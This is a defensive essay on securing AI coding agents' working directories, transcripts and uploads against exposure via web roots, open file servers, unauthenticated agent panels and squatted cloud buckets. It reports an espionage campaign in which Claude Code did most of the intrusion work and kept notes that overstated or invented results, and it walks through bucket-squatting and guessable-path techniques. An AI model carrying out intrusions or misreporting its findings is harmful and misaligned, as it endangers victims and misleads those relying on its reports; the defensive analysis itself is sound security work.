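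The people in this collection were careless enough to leave their files exposed, so they may have written more revealing things in them than most users would. But their programs wrote the same types of files as a developer's do. A developer with nothing to hide has less reason to watch what goes into a prompt, and would naturally write about an employer's internal systems.

### Notes meant for the next person

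Most of the maps described so far were by-products, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that an agent kept systematically. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. By its estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

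In one of the successful break-ins, Claude mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases. Across the campaign, it tested stolen credentials against internal services and worked out which services each one opened and with what privileges. It kept structured markdown notes on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, the techniques it had used and how far the attack had got.

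With these notes, the attackers could resume after an interruption or hand a campaign to another operator. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access on to other teams. The notes would also help a stranger who found them, because the agent had already matched the stolen passwords to their systems. A stolen password may be of little use to someone who doesn't know which system it belongs to.

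The notes were not fully reliable. Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down. More recent models may make fewer such mistakes, but even an accurate map becomes outdated as companies switch off servers and change permissions.

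Mistakes make leaked notes less valuable to a thief, who may waste time on a server that no longer exists. The organisation that the notes describe benefits less from these mistakes. If it finds 40 reported weaknesses in a leaked folder and suspects that half are imaginary, it still has to test all 40 to find the real ones.

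## The argument for treating the whole directory as sensitive

There is a good argument for treating an agent's working, state and scratch directories as sensitive stores, meaning places that their owner protects according to the worst thing they may hold. A clinic treats its cabinet of patients' files this way. Most of the pages are appointment letters, but some are diagnoses, and the clinic locks the whole cabinet because nobody wants to sort the pages every evening to see which ones need a lock.

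People's habits for protecting other stores of technical material don't quite fit an agent's directory. A secrets vault, for example, is a program for storing credentials that people put there on purpose. It can release them one at a time and record who requested each one. An agent's directory has a few credentials mixed into thousands of lines of other text, and anyone who can open a transcript can read everything in it.

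An ordinary log records events that a programmer chose in advance. For example, Anthropic collects operational statistics from Claude Code, such as speed and reliability, without any code or file paths. Programmers sometimes log secrets by mistake, as in the deployment log that contained the invented shop's password, but someone can find the line of code that printed the password and fix it. A transcript records whatever the agent reads, so there is no single line of code to fix when a password appears in it.

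A source repository is meant to be shared. People choose what to commit, and colleagues often review it. An agent's working directory is usually a repository too, so files meant for the whole team sit next to files that nobody has checked.

### The premises and the conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent can write down whatever it can read.
2. Nobody can list in advance what it will write.
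3. The collection is worth more to an intruder than its items are separately.
4. Makers of agent programs chose the default locations and permissions for convenience.

An agent's working directory should get the protection required by the most sensitive system the agent could reach, whatever the project is called. Suppose a developer has the company's payroll and a website for the canteen's lunch menu on the same laptop. If the agent working on the menu can open the payroll folder, the files in its working directory need the same protection as payroll data. The developer could also stop the agent from opening that folder, which is probably less work.

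### Do the contents need protecting?

One objection to the first premise is that agent programs limit what their agents read. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools open anything outside the folder where it started. But Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, and a busy user may simply approve. A sandbox that blocks reading is a stronger basis for the objection, because the agent can't write down what it never sees. It still supports the conclusion, though, since an agent that can read less leaves files that need less protection. Codex's default sandbox doesn't have this effect, because its file limits apply only to writing.

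People should try to remove secrets from the directory, because a thief can use a password at once, but removal works only if somebody knows what to look for and where. This weakens a more popular objection, that people should remove the secrets instead of guarding the whole directory. The blogger Rentier Digital had a vault, rules that blocked the agent from certain files, and a tool that supplied keys only when a program ran, and still ended up with 600 secrets in plain text. This is one person's account of one machine, but the problem is general, because a program has to get a key from the vault to use it, and can then print it.

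Even perfect removal would leave the findings and the map, such as the invented wholesaler's five lines.

An intruder could often work out the map anyway, which counts against the third premise. In a company with two servers, a stolen map might save an intruder only ten minutes, and agents that scan networks by themselves are making this work easier. But scanning can still set off alarms, a risk that Kramer designed Blacklight to reduce, and it can't find everything. A scan might show that the wholesaler's build-2 lacks an update, but not that the company has put the update off until January.

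### Are the files protected already?

The user's account gives the files some protection. Classmethod's *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* shows a transcript with the permissions `-rw-------`, which let only its owner read or write it. Someone at Anthropic evidently considered privacy, so the fourth premise is too strong as stated.

The defaults don't depend on what the files contain. A lunch menu and a payroll file get the same folder, the same permissions and no encryption. Agent makers could protect some files better. According to SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, a post by the makers of a tool for managing secrets, Codex lets users keep the login tokens for tool servers in the operating system's protected credential store. Claude Code on Linux offers only a plain-text file. Account permissions don't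 protect copies that leave the machine.

The hardest objection to answer is that anyone who can read the files already controls the machine and could do worse things than read them. This is largely right for malware running under the user's account. Encryption wouldn't help much against such malware, which can usually read whatever the user has unlocked.

However, someone who finds a transcript on a web server or in a downloaded package can't run commands on the developer's laptop. Even an intruder who controls the laptop can learn more from the transcripts, because they describe past work on systems the laptop can no longer access. If a developer finished a job for a bank in March and lost access to its systems, an intruder who takes over the laptop in April can't log in to the bank, but can read in the transcripts how its network is laid out. Kramer adds that permission files can show where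 the agent has broader access than the intruder's own program does.

### What it costs

Strict handling slows people down. A developer who wants to attach a transcript to a bug report about an agent program has to read it first. A colleague who wants to know why the agent deleted a table has to ask for access. If the rules are annoying enough, people will copy transcripts somewhere more convenient, and the files will be less safe than before.

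Keeping the directory out of a web server's folder or a published package takes a few minutes and doesn't slow the agent. Separate encrypted storage takes more work than most projects justify. This is a good reason to let protection depend on reach instead of applying the strictest rules everywhere.

### What penetration testers do

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester collects hostnames, configurations, working passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws, and an agent's directory may contain the same things. Malone's *Six Tips for Managing Penetration Test Data* describes an archive of evidence that helps the tester plan further attacks and the customer fix the flaws.

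The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published recommendations for handling such material long before coding agents existed. In NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) advise testers and customers to agree on data handling before the test, in the plan that lists which systems the testers may touch. The plan should cover how testers will store the data during and after the test, send it, and remove it from their machines. The guide warns that the data would give an adversary "a blueprint and roadmap" for attacking the organisation.

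Here are some of its recommendations next to what Claude Code does by default on a laptop:

| NIST's recommendation for test data | Claude Code's default |
|---|---|
| Log each command with its time, tool and target | The transcript records commands and their output |
| Keep the data apart from everyday systems | It is in the home folder of an everyday computer |
| Give access only to people whose role requires it | Any program under the user's account can normally read it |
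| Encrypt the data, with a login separate from the computer's | Plain text |
| Decide before the test how long to keep it | 30 days for transcripts, no limit for prompt history and notes |

The first row is the only one where the two agree. NIST wants a full record, partly so that a company can tell its testers' actions from a real attacker's, and it wants strict handling because the record is full. When the data is no longer needed, it must be deleted so that recovery tools can't restore it. If outside testers may not keep any data, someone from the customer's side should check that it has been deleted.

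Testing firms can evidently work this way. Secure Ideas (2021) says it keeps final reports for a long time but destroys scan results and other client data shortly after finishing the report. It stores data on a tester's machine in an encrypted archive with automatic clean-up.

The comparison has limits. Testers look for weaknesses, while a developer's agent mostly comes across them by accident, so an ordinary transcript probably contains far fewer. Some of NIST's advice, such as locking a laptop in the hotel safe, would also be excessive for most developers. But a test ends after some weeks, while a developer may use an agent every day for years. The customer also knows that the testers' records exist, whereas the owner of a database may not know that somebody's agent kept a record of querying it.

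### Official guidance on agents

The main government guidance on agents comes from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) warns that agent systems are an attractive target because they bring together prompts, an organisation's data and secrets such as API keys. This warning is close to the third premise.

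The agencies recommend keeping records of an agent's activity, including prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. To protect these records from the agent, they say it should have no write access to its logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. Claude Code's transcripts on a laptop don't meet this standard, because the agent runs under the account that owns them and can normally change them.

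But the agencies make no specific recommendation about who may read the logs, whether to encrypt them or when to delete them. An organisation that followed only the advice on logging would have a more complete record of its systems than before, but perhaps no better protection for that record. The agencies do advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive, and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. This would make the logs less dangerous, but many developers already use agents beyond these limits.

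*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes NIST's plan for more detailed rules, which will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI (which the US government now calls "super intelligence"). As of 20 October 2026, the parts on single agents and groups of agents were still proposals, and the only outline available for comment concerned predictive AI. Until the rest appears, the guide for penetration testers is the more useful NIST document for deciding how to store agent files.

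### How far an agent can reach

Letting protection follow reach requires some way of judging it. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, surveyed research on the security of AI-assisted programming and defined six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggests the next words or lines | The line being written |
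| 1 | Writes pieces of code on request | The piece the developer uses |
| 2 | Proposes edits across several files | The repository, once a person accepts the edits |
| 3 | Runs commands and uses outside tools, under supervision | The developer's machine, the build server and connected services |
| 4 | Plans, tests and submits changes without step-by-step approval | Shared infrastructure and live systems |
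| 5 | Starts tasks on its own | Anything its policy allows |

The levels describe how somebody uses an agent, so the same product can be at level 2 on one machine and level 4 on another. Files from level 3 and above need particular care because they may describe systems well outside the project.

The table needs some adjustment because Jha and colleagues are mainly concerned with what an agent can do, and for stored files, what the agent can read matters more. An agent that needs approval for every edit may still be able to open every file in the home folder. The state directory also serves all projects on a machine, so it needs enough protection for the most sensitive of them.

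### Hard cases

Suppose an agent corrects the spelling in an open-source program's public manual and has no credentials except its login for the model. If it runs in a fresh container with a copy of the manual, only the login needs much protection, because the other files are public text and a conversation about the corrections.

If the same agent runs on the maintainer's everyday laptop, it may be able to read private keys and clients' projects. Under the rule, its transcript then needs strict protection, even though it is probably still about commas. That is probably excessive for this session, but nobody can be sure without reading the transcript. What the agent can reach should therefore determine a file's initial protection, which the owner can relax after checking the contents. Using the container next time would be easier than doing that check.

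A security agent in a closed laboratory is a harder case because the rule gives its directory too little protection. The agent tests a copy of a commercial firewall on a network with no outside connection, so the most sensitive system it can reach is an empty test machine. But if it finds a flaw, that finding also applies to hospitals that use the same firewall. Protection should therefore also follow the most sensitive system that the findings apply to. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports Australian advice to isolate agents and keep comprehensive logs. Isolation helps while the files are inside, but somebody will eventually take the report out of the laboratory.

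Some people publish transcripts on purpose, to teach others or to support a research result. They can still treat the directory as sensitive and publish only a copy that someone has checked. A secret scanner can't replace that check, because it would pass all five of the wholesaler's lines. The transcript in Classmethod's listing is 5.3 megabytes, which would be nearly 900,000 words of plain English, or about 60 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. This is only a rough figure, since much of a transcript is code and formatting, but few people would read even a tenth of it carefully. A session meant for publication should therefore run where the agent can reach only public material.

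Teams commit a memory file such as `CLAUDE.md` so that everyone's agent gets the same instructions, which wouldn't work if access to it were restricted. The file is short enough for somebody to read before committing it, and they should check whether everyone who can open the repository may know what it contains. "Run the tests before each commit" is fine in public. "Suppliers upload their stock lists to build-2" helps the agent, but it also reveals part of how the organization's systems are laid out. Anthropic notes that Claude reads `CLAUDE.md` as guidance, so the file doesn't have to contain the machine's name. The instruction can be to ask the user which server to use, or to look in a settings file that stays out of the repository.

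## Agent files served by a web server

An agent's files may end up in a web root, the folder that a web server makes public. Outsiders can then download them without breaking into anything.

### How a web address becomes a file

Suppose an online shop keeps its pages in `/var/www/shop`, its web root, and a visitor opens `https://shop.example/help/returns.html`. The browser requests `/help/returns.html` from the machine called `shop.example`. The server puts the web root in front of that path, opens `/var/www/shop/help/returns.html` and sends back the contents with the code 200, which means success. The server returns 404 if the file doesn't exist and 403 if it isn't allowed to send it.

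When a requested address points to a folder, the server looks there for an index page, usually `index.html`. If there is none, the server either refuses the request or returns a directory listing, a page of links to the files in the folder, depending on its settings.

If an agent saves `deploy-failure.md` in `/var/www/shop`, the report is immediately public at `https://shop.example/deploy-failure.md`, even if no page links to it and nobody meant to publish it.

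File permissions sometimes prevent a web server from serving an agent's files. Servers such as nginx normally read files under their own account, and Claude Code makes its transcripts readable only by the user, so nginx would return a 403 error for a transcript even if it were in the web root. Reports and scripts usually have looser permissions. A web server that the user or their agent starts from the user's own account can read everything the user can.

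### Listings, guessed paths and agent interfaces

If directory listing is on, a visitor who knows only the server's address can use an ordinary download tool to follow the links and copy the whole folder.

When directory listing is off, a visitor has to know or guess a file's name. Many agent files are easy to guess because a program uses the same names on every machine. A visitor can try `/.claude/settings.local.json` and `/.codex/auth.json` on any site. Transcripts are harder to guess, since Claude Code names each one after a long random session identifier. The prompt history is always named `history.jsonl`, so a visitor is more likely to get the user's prompts than the agent's answers.

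Some agent programs also have a web interface where users assign tasks and read results. The interface fetches sessions and settings from the agent's folders, so it can expose them even if those folders are outside any web root. Their safety then depends on who can reach the interface and whether it requires a login.

### How the files get there

An agent sometimes works directly on a live site. For example, someone might log in to the server to fix a broken page, start Claude Code in `/var/www/shop` and pick "don't ask again" for a few commands. Claude Code saves these approvals in a `.claude` folder inside the web root, and any report the agent writes may go there too.

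In other cases, the agent works elsewhere and deployment copies its files to the web server. Copying a whole project folder usually includes its hidden folders, as does downloading the git repository to the server if somebody has committed them. Stevens (2025), in *Honeypot*, warned about deploying repositories to websites after seeing requests for folders such as `.git` and `.github` on a honeypot, a decoy machine that records attempts to access it.

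The quickest way to expose a folder is to start a file server in it. This command, which works on any computer with Python, is popular for moving a file between machines or previewing a page:

```
python3 -m http.server 8888
```

It serves the folder it starts in, lists hidden files along with the others, and requires no password. The number is the port, which identifies the program a connection is for. By default the server listens on every network interface. A computer has one for each network connection, such as cable or Wi-Fi, and a local one, 127.0.0.1, that only programs on the same machine can use. On a laptop at home, the router usually blocks connections from the internet, so only other devices in the house can read the folder. A rented server often has nothing that blocks these connections.

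Preview servers for web development often listen only on the local interface, but many have an option that opens them to the network. An agent may add that option if the user says the page won't load on a phone.

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an agent that exposed its owner's files this way in 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker was sending instructions to Hermes, an open-source agent program, through the messaging service Telegram. In response to one instruction, Hermes ran the command above in the hacker's home folder, `/home/worker`, although a folder containing only the needed file would have been enough. This exposed API keys, attack scripts, target lists, command history, Hermes's session logs and the settings of several agent programs.

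The hacker had emptied attack folders after use and limited what Codex stored, but these precautions did not protect the files still in the home folder. An honest developer who gives an agent the same freedom could make the same mistake, and might have less reason to check for it.

### Open directories in 2026

CloudSEK found another home folder on a Python file server on port 18080. Its crawler counted 142,262 files in 21,442 directories. The folder belonged to a Chinese-speaking criminal who was active from 10 to 28 July 2026 and ran Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents with their approval prompts turned off. It held the agents' transcripts, his command history and 12,048 records of hacked WordPress websites, each with an administrator account he had created. A second server of his had the same kind of open folder on the same port, so he probably did this habitually.

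Some of the stolen data came from phishing sites that had tricked people into entering the recovery phrases of their cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone who has a wallet's recovery phrase can empty it. The phishers stored the phrases in a publicly readable database. The criminal copied the database, which included phrases from 368 victims, and left his copy in a folder that was also publicly readable.

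The Bissa server, which The DFIR Report found in April 2026, contained more than 13,000 files in over 150 directories. Its owner used Claude Code and OpenClaw to run and improve a program that broke into websites and collected their passwords and keys. The program saved stolen `.env` files in a `results/` folder, then uploaded them to cloud storage. According to transcripts, Claude Code read the program's code and worked out why it had missed targets. The server also held a tax adviser's records, with clients' social security numbers and bank details.

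*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) describes the third case, which involves three open directories on one server in Hong Kong. Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, captured 145 files on 9 July 2026, 62 on 10 July and 378 on 13 July, totalling 470 megabytes. The files included attack code, stolen credentials and Hermes's logs from inside the ministry's network.

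One log listed documents on a ministry web server, including personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io found no evidence that the attacker had copied the documents, but anyone who opened the directory could learn where they were. Other logs described possible ways to gain administrator rights on the ministry's machines. Thailand's cyber security authorities received a warning on 15 July.

Hermes had saved its output in a folder called `hermes-results/`, in files whose names begin with `call_`. Hunt.io searched its index of open directories for the same pattern and got 575 results. Each result is one file on one machine, and the Hong Kong server alone had five such files, so the number of machines is probably much lower. Only the beginning of each file name is predictable, though Hunt.io describes the names as predictable without this qualification. The rest is a long random string, so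 a stranger would have had little chance of guessing a name if directory listing had been turned off.

### Interfaces without a login

In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) describe a honeypot they set up for the AI security company Pillar Security in January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot. The honeypot looked like OpenClaw's gateway, the part that is always running, and the first probes arrived within minutes.

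Until 26 January, the real gateway let anyone in if its owner had not set a password or token. It also had a flaw that affected more careful owners. Many people put such a program behind a reverse proxy, a web server that passes on requests from the internet. When the proxy ran on the same machine, every request seemed to come from 127.0.0.1, so the gateway treated the sender as a local user who needed no login. An update on 26 January fixed this flaw, and others that day made a login compulsory.

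In one recorded session, the visitor checked whether the gateway was real, then requested lists of agents and sessions, and then the settings. On a real gateway, the settings would have included plain-text keys for the model provider and chat services. Other visitors asked for the chat history, and one tried to print every stored session file with a command that the real gateway would not have run. Requests for a list of connected machines made up 16% of the traffic.

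Fogel and Cohen infer that attackers were finding unpatched gateways, because some tried to use an old version of the gateway's protocol. These attempts show only that somebody thought the old version was worth trying. One address sent 67% of the traffic, so most of it may have come from a few people. The interest seems to have lasted, since Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* later reported sustained attacks on the company's honeypots, including decoy tool servers.

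Exposed gateways are common among ordinary users. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, checks in late March 2026 found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations facing the internet. More than 15,000 of them, or about 3%, had known flaws that would let an attacker run commands. The gateway is meant for the user's own machine, but users often expose it by installing it in the cloud, by choosing to make it public or by making a mistake with Docker, a program that runs software in containers. These figures are second-hand, and an installation that faces the internet may still require a login.

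The same caution applies to Hermes. Hunt.io's search for its web interface returned 5,900 events in a month. Hunt.io describes this as a census of exposed panels, but one panel can produce many events, and the panel requires a password. The password offers little protection if it is stored with the exposed files, though. Hunt.io learned the password for the Hong Kong server's panel from material the attacker had left on the server.

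Other agent programs have no login at all. One is Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates agents as they look for weaknesses in a target and try to break in. In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, slabb (2026) used four commands to start a copy with its attack mode off, and could read everything the agents had put on their shared "blackboard". The title refers to a hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies while a researcher watched, as Reuters reported in October in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026).

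*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) found more than 20 exposed Cairn panels that probably belonged to criminals. A "considerable number" of others seemed to belong to legitimate penetration testers, so anyone who found those panels may have been able to see the security weaknesses of the testers' clients.

Tool servers can expose files too. *Exposed AI Agents in the Wild* (Paz Slavin and Zamir, September 2025) describes a public MCP server that controlled a web browser and needed no login. By giving it tasks, Paz Slavin and Zamir could list folders and read files on its host machine. They read only harmless system files, but the same method might have reached an agent's transcripts if the machine held any.

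### What about ordinary websites?

The open directories in these cases all belonged to attackers, which is unsurprising for three reasons. Researchers can publish a criminal's files fairly freely, but would normally report an ordinary company's exposure privately. Companies such as Hunt.io also search specifically for attack tools. And criminals often need file servers to get their programs onto hacked machines; the attacker in Hong Kong used the 10 July directory for this. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026), on cryptocurrency fraud, describes prompts and command history in another exposed web directory. These cases are good evidence of how much one open folder can reveal, but they give little indication of how many honest developers have one.

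Scanners look for agent files on ordinary sites. Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, counted 52 requests to one sensor between 10 March and 13 April, for files including Claude Code's login, OpenClaw's secrets and a database in OpenClaw's working directory. All seemed to come from one address. HoneyLabs' *What scanners are actually trying against AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a 45-minute sweep on 18 May, also from one address. The sweep requested Claude Code's `history.jsonl` as well as several agents' logins, so whoever ran it wanted more than credentials.

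*Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examines 14 days of logs from a small, unremarkable web host. About 200 requests concerned AI, though many were for tool servers or models rather than files. The scanners checked whether Claude Code's login file existed before trying to download it, which saves time when scanning a very large number of sites. The host had none of the files they were looking for.

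If a scanner finds a key, its owner may have very little time to revoke it before someone tries to use it. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) put fake Amazon cloud keys on several honeypots. In six days in late August and early September, visitors took 52 sets, and in two cases somebody tried to use the keys about ten seconds later. The scanner also requested `.claude.json` and the tool server settings of Cursor, another coding agent. But hrbrmstr had planted the keys in `.env` files, so the experiment measures how quickly thieves use keys, not how often scanners find agent files.

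Nobody appears to have published a count of ordinary websites that serve agent files. Researchers could make one by running existing scanner checks on a large sample of sites. Pentest-Tools.com's *Claude Code Project Settings Exposure* (2026) covers settings files, and S4E's *AI Rule Artifact File Disclosure Scanner* covers instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. They would have to confirm the results, because many sites return their home page with a 200 status even when the requested file doesn't exist.

 

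### Controls, strongest first

1. Keep agent files outside the web root. The agent works on a copy of the site in another folder, never on the live one. A web server that only serves files from its web root then can't send the agent's files, whatever their names are. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, gives the same advice for `.env`, `.git` and cloud credential files.
2. Publish only a build folder. Many web projects have a build step that writes the finished pages to a folder such as `dist/`, and the owner can deploy that folder alone. An agent might still save a report there, or the build might copy a hidden folder into it, so it's worth making the build fail if `.claude/` or `.codex/` appears in the result.
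3. Make file servers and agent interfaces listen on the local interface. For the Python server, this means adding `--bind 127.0.0.1` to the command. A user on another computer can still connect through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that uses their normal login to the machine. A reverse proxy undoes this protection by passing on requests from outside.
4. Require a login. This is necessary for any interface that other people can reach, but one stolen password may then open everything. OpenClaw's gateway, for example, gave its full settings, including keys, to anyone who had logged in.
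5. Add deny rules, which tell the server to refuse certain paths. 4n6Beat's *IR Playbook* recommends rules against hidden files on every web server that faces the internet. They work only for names that somebody thought of.
6. Turn directory listing off. This hides files with random names, such as transcripts, but does nothing for files whose names a stranger can guess.

The last two take a minute and are worth doing on any site, but they shouldn't be the only protection.

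If someone needs to fetch a file from a temporary web server, the safest way is to copy only that file into a new, empty folder, start the server there, and stop it after the download. A user can put this in the agent's standing instructions, though the agent may not always follow them.

### An nginx example

The shop's owner has let an agent work in the live site, and the web root now looks like this:

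```
/var/www/shop/
├── index.html
├── deploy-failure.md
├── .claude/
│   └── settings.local.json
└── results/
    └── orders-db.txt
```

The owner turns listing off and adds a rule against hidden files:

```
server {
    listen      80;
    server_name shop.example;
    root        /var/www/shop;
    autoindex   off;

    location ~ /\.(?!well-known/) {
        return 404;
    }
}
```

`autoindex` is nginx's name for directory listing. The `location` rule applies to any path containing a slash followed by a dot, so it covers `.claude`, `.env` and `.git`. It excludes `.well-known`, a folder that certificate services use to check who controls a site.

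The table shows the answers to expect from nginx if its account can read all the files. The first column of answers is for the same site with directory listing on and no rule. The last column is for the site after the owner has moved the project to `/srv/shop` and changed the web root to `/srv/shop/dist`, which contains only the finished pages.

| Request | Listing on, no rule | Listing off, with the rule | Build folder only |
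|---|---|---|---|
| `/` | 200, home page | 200, home page | 200, home page |
| `/.claude/settings.local.json` | 200, the file | 404 | 404 |
| `/results/` | 200, a listing | 403 | 404 |
| `/results/orders-db.txt` | 200, the file | 200, the file | 404 |
| `/deploy-failure.md` | 200, the file | 200, the file | 404 |

The rule protects the saved approvals but not the agent's report or its results, because those names don't start with a dot. Turning off directory listing hides the contents of `results/`, but anyone who guesses the filename `orders-db.txt` can still download it. The owner could add a rule for `/results/`, but it wouldn't cover a later folder that the agent named `output/`. Changing the web root protects both folders.

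Files missing from a directory listing can also still be accessible. nginx leaves hidden files out of its listings but still sends them on request, so an owner who sees no `.claude` folder in the listing should request the settings file directly. The command `curl -i http://shop.example/.claude/settings.local.json` shows the HTTP status code and the contents of the response. It's best to run it from outside the owner's network, since a firewall or proxy may change the response.

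Some sites have no build folder. WordPress, for instance, runs its program files from inside the web root, so the owner can't keep the source code out of it. The agent can still work on a copy elsewhere, and the deployment can copy a fixed list of files and folders to the live site. A list of what to copy is safer than a list of what to leave out, because a new folder the agent creates stays private until somebody adds it to the list.

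## Agent files in cloud storage buckets

Cloud storage services such as Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage keep customers' files in buckets. Like a web root, a bucket can be open to the public, but its files are on the provider's machines and a few settings control who can access them.

Some agent tools upload a whole workspace to a bucket so that a cloud service can scan it. An agent in a temporary container has to save its results elsewhere, such as in a bucket, before the container disappears. Agents on different machines can also use a bucket to pass files to each other. Criminals use buckets too, as the owner of the Bissa server did for stolen `.env` files.

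An agent's user may not notice that a bucket is involved. Google's Cloud Run, a service that runs containers, can attach a bucket to a container as an ordinary folder. If an agent saves `report.md` in that folder, Cloud Run copies it to the bucket.

### Listing, reading and signed links

Listing a bucket's file names, reading a file and uploading one each require a separate permission. For each request, the provider checks who sent it and whether the rules allow that operation. On Amazon S3, one set of rules belongs to the bucket and another to the user or program making the request. If the bucket is in somebody else's account, both sets must allow the request. New buckets are normally private.

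If the owner lets the public list a bucket's files but not read them, strangers see only the file names, though they can still learn something from a name such as `unpaid-invoices-2026.csv`. If the public can read files but not list them, a stranger needs a file's exact name, as on a web server with directory listing turned off. Names such as `.claude/settings.local.json` are as easy to guess in a bucket as on a web server.

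A signed link is a web address that lets anyone who has it download one file from a private bucket until the link expires. It contains the expiry time and a signature made with its creator's credentials. The rest of the bucket stays private, so a signed link is a good way to send one report to one person. But if an agent creates the link, the transcript will contain it, and anyone who reads the transcript before the link expires can download the file too.

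### Uploading to somebody else's bucket

The owner of a public bucket can make it private again, but someone who uploads files to a stranger's bucket can't, and usually can't delete the files or find out who has read them.

This mistake is possible because customers share one set of bucket names. Once a customer of Google Cloud has a bucket called `test`, no other customer can create one with that name. An attacker can therefore register a name that somebody else's program is going to use, which is known as bucket squatting. Amiad, in *Kicking the Bucket*, describes several such flaws that the security company Focal Security reported to Google. The attack works like this:

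1. The attacker learns how a program names its bucket, for example from its public source code, and fills in the parts that vary, such as the victim's account number.
2. The attacker creates a bucket with that name and lets other customers read from it and write to it.
3. The victim runs the program for the first time. The program asks whether the bucket exists, and the provider answers yes, whoever owns it.
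4. The program therefore skips creating a bucket and uploads the victim's files to the attacker's.
5. The attacker reads the files, or changes them before the victim's program reads them back.

The attacker needs no access to the victim's account, and the victim sees no error. The attack fails if the attacker can't predict the bucket's name, if the victim already owns the bucket, or if the program checks who owns it.

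Deleting a bucket can create the same problem, because its name becomes available again. Unit 42 studied how attackers could take over such names to receive logs that the old owner's systems were still sending, but it had not seen a real attacker do this.

Squatting was a known problem before agents became common. *Bucket Monopoly* reports that Aqua Security researchers found critical flaws involving predictable bucket names in six services from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in February 2024. The same mistake has since appeared in tools made for agents.

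### The AWS Security Agent flaws

AWS Security Agent looks for weaknesses in code and running applications. A developer can use it from inside the coding programs Claude Code and Kiro. According to AWS's *Run code security scans from your IDE*, a tool server on the developer's machine packs the project into a ZIP archive and uploads it to a bucket, where the service reads it. Even a scan of a few changed lines uploads the whole repository, so that the service has context.

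On 10 September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) disclosed that neither the Claude Code plugin nor the tool server checked who owned the bucket. (A CVE number identifies a publicly reported flaw.) An attacker who had registered the bucket's name first might obtain the project's private source code from a single upload, "including credentials and infrastructure state contained in that archive". Infrastructure state is the record that tools such as Terraform keep of the cloud resources they have built, so an attacker could use it to find the systems that the credentials open.

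AWS says that the archive leaves out `.git`, build output and some other folders, and AWS Labs' *Security Agent MCP Server* adds that it skips any file that git ignores. Many projects have git ignore `.env`, which would keep that file out. A report that an agent wrote yesterday, such as the invented shop's `deploy-failure.md`, would probably be included, because nobody has added it to the ignore list.

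The bucket's name was `security-agent-scans-<account-id>-<region>`. An AWS account number is not secret, since it is part of many cloud resource identifiers that appear in code, logs and documentation. The region is the group of data centres that stores the bucket, and the tool uses `us-east-1` unless the user changes it. An attacker who knew a company's account number could often have guessed the full name on the first try.

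AWS fixed the flaws with version 1.1.0 of the plugin and version 0.2.0 of the tool server. The bucket name is still predictable, but AWS's *setup-security-agent* skill, which gives an agent instructions for preparing the service, now requires the owner's account number in every storage request. If another account owns the bucket, the request fails and the agent must stop without uploading anything.

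Upgrading does not recover a name that somebody else has taken, because the bucket is in the other person's account and new software on the victim's machine can't change that. Nor does it bring back archives that earlier versions sent there. AWS advises users to check that they own the bucket, or to create it themselves before first use. For an account with the number 111122223333, this command does the check:

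```
aws s3api head-bucket \
  --bucket security-agent-scans-111122223333-us-east-1 \
  --expected-bucket-owner 111122223333
```

If the ownership check succeeds, the bucket belongs to the user's account. A 404 error means nobody has taken the name, so the user can still create the bucket. A 403 error means another account owns the bucket or the user's login lacks permission to check it. Anyone who has already run scans and finds that a stranger owns the bucket should treat every credential in the project as stolen.

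Even after the fix, a squatter who takes a user's bucket name can force that user to switch regions or modify the skill. The skill always builds the name from the account and region, and has no setting for a different one. AWS credits Nadav Claude Cohen of glow.io with reporting the flaws, and does not mention any attacks that used them.

### Google's Agentspace and altered files

Agentspace, which Google now calls Gemini Enterprise, lets a company's agents work with its internal data. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cyber security institute, Agentspace used buckets with predictable names to store error logs and data it was importing. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10.

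| | AWS Security Agent | Google Agentspace |
|---|---|---|
| Files sent to the bucket | An archive of the developer's project | Error logs, and company data on its way into the service |
| Bucket name | `security-agent-scans-<account-id>-<region>` | `<project_number>_<location>_import_<data_source_type>` (for imports) |
| Fix | Users must upgrade | Google updated the service, and users need do nothing |
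| Date of the fix or advisory | Advisory on 10 September 2026 | Versions after 12 December 2025 are fixed |

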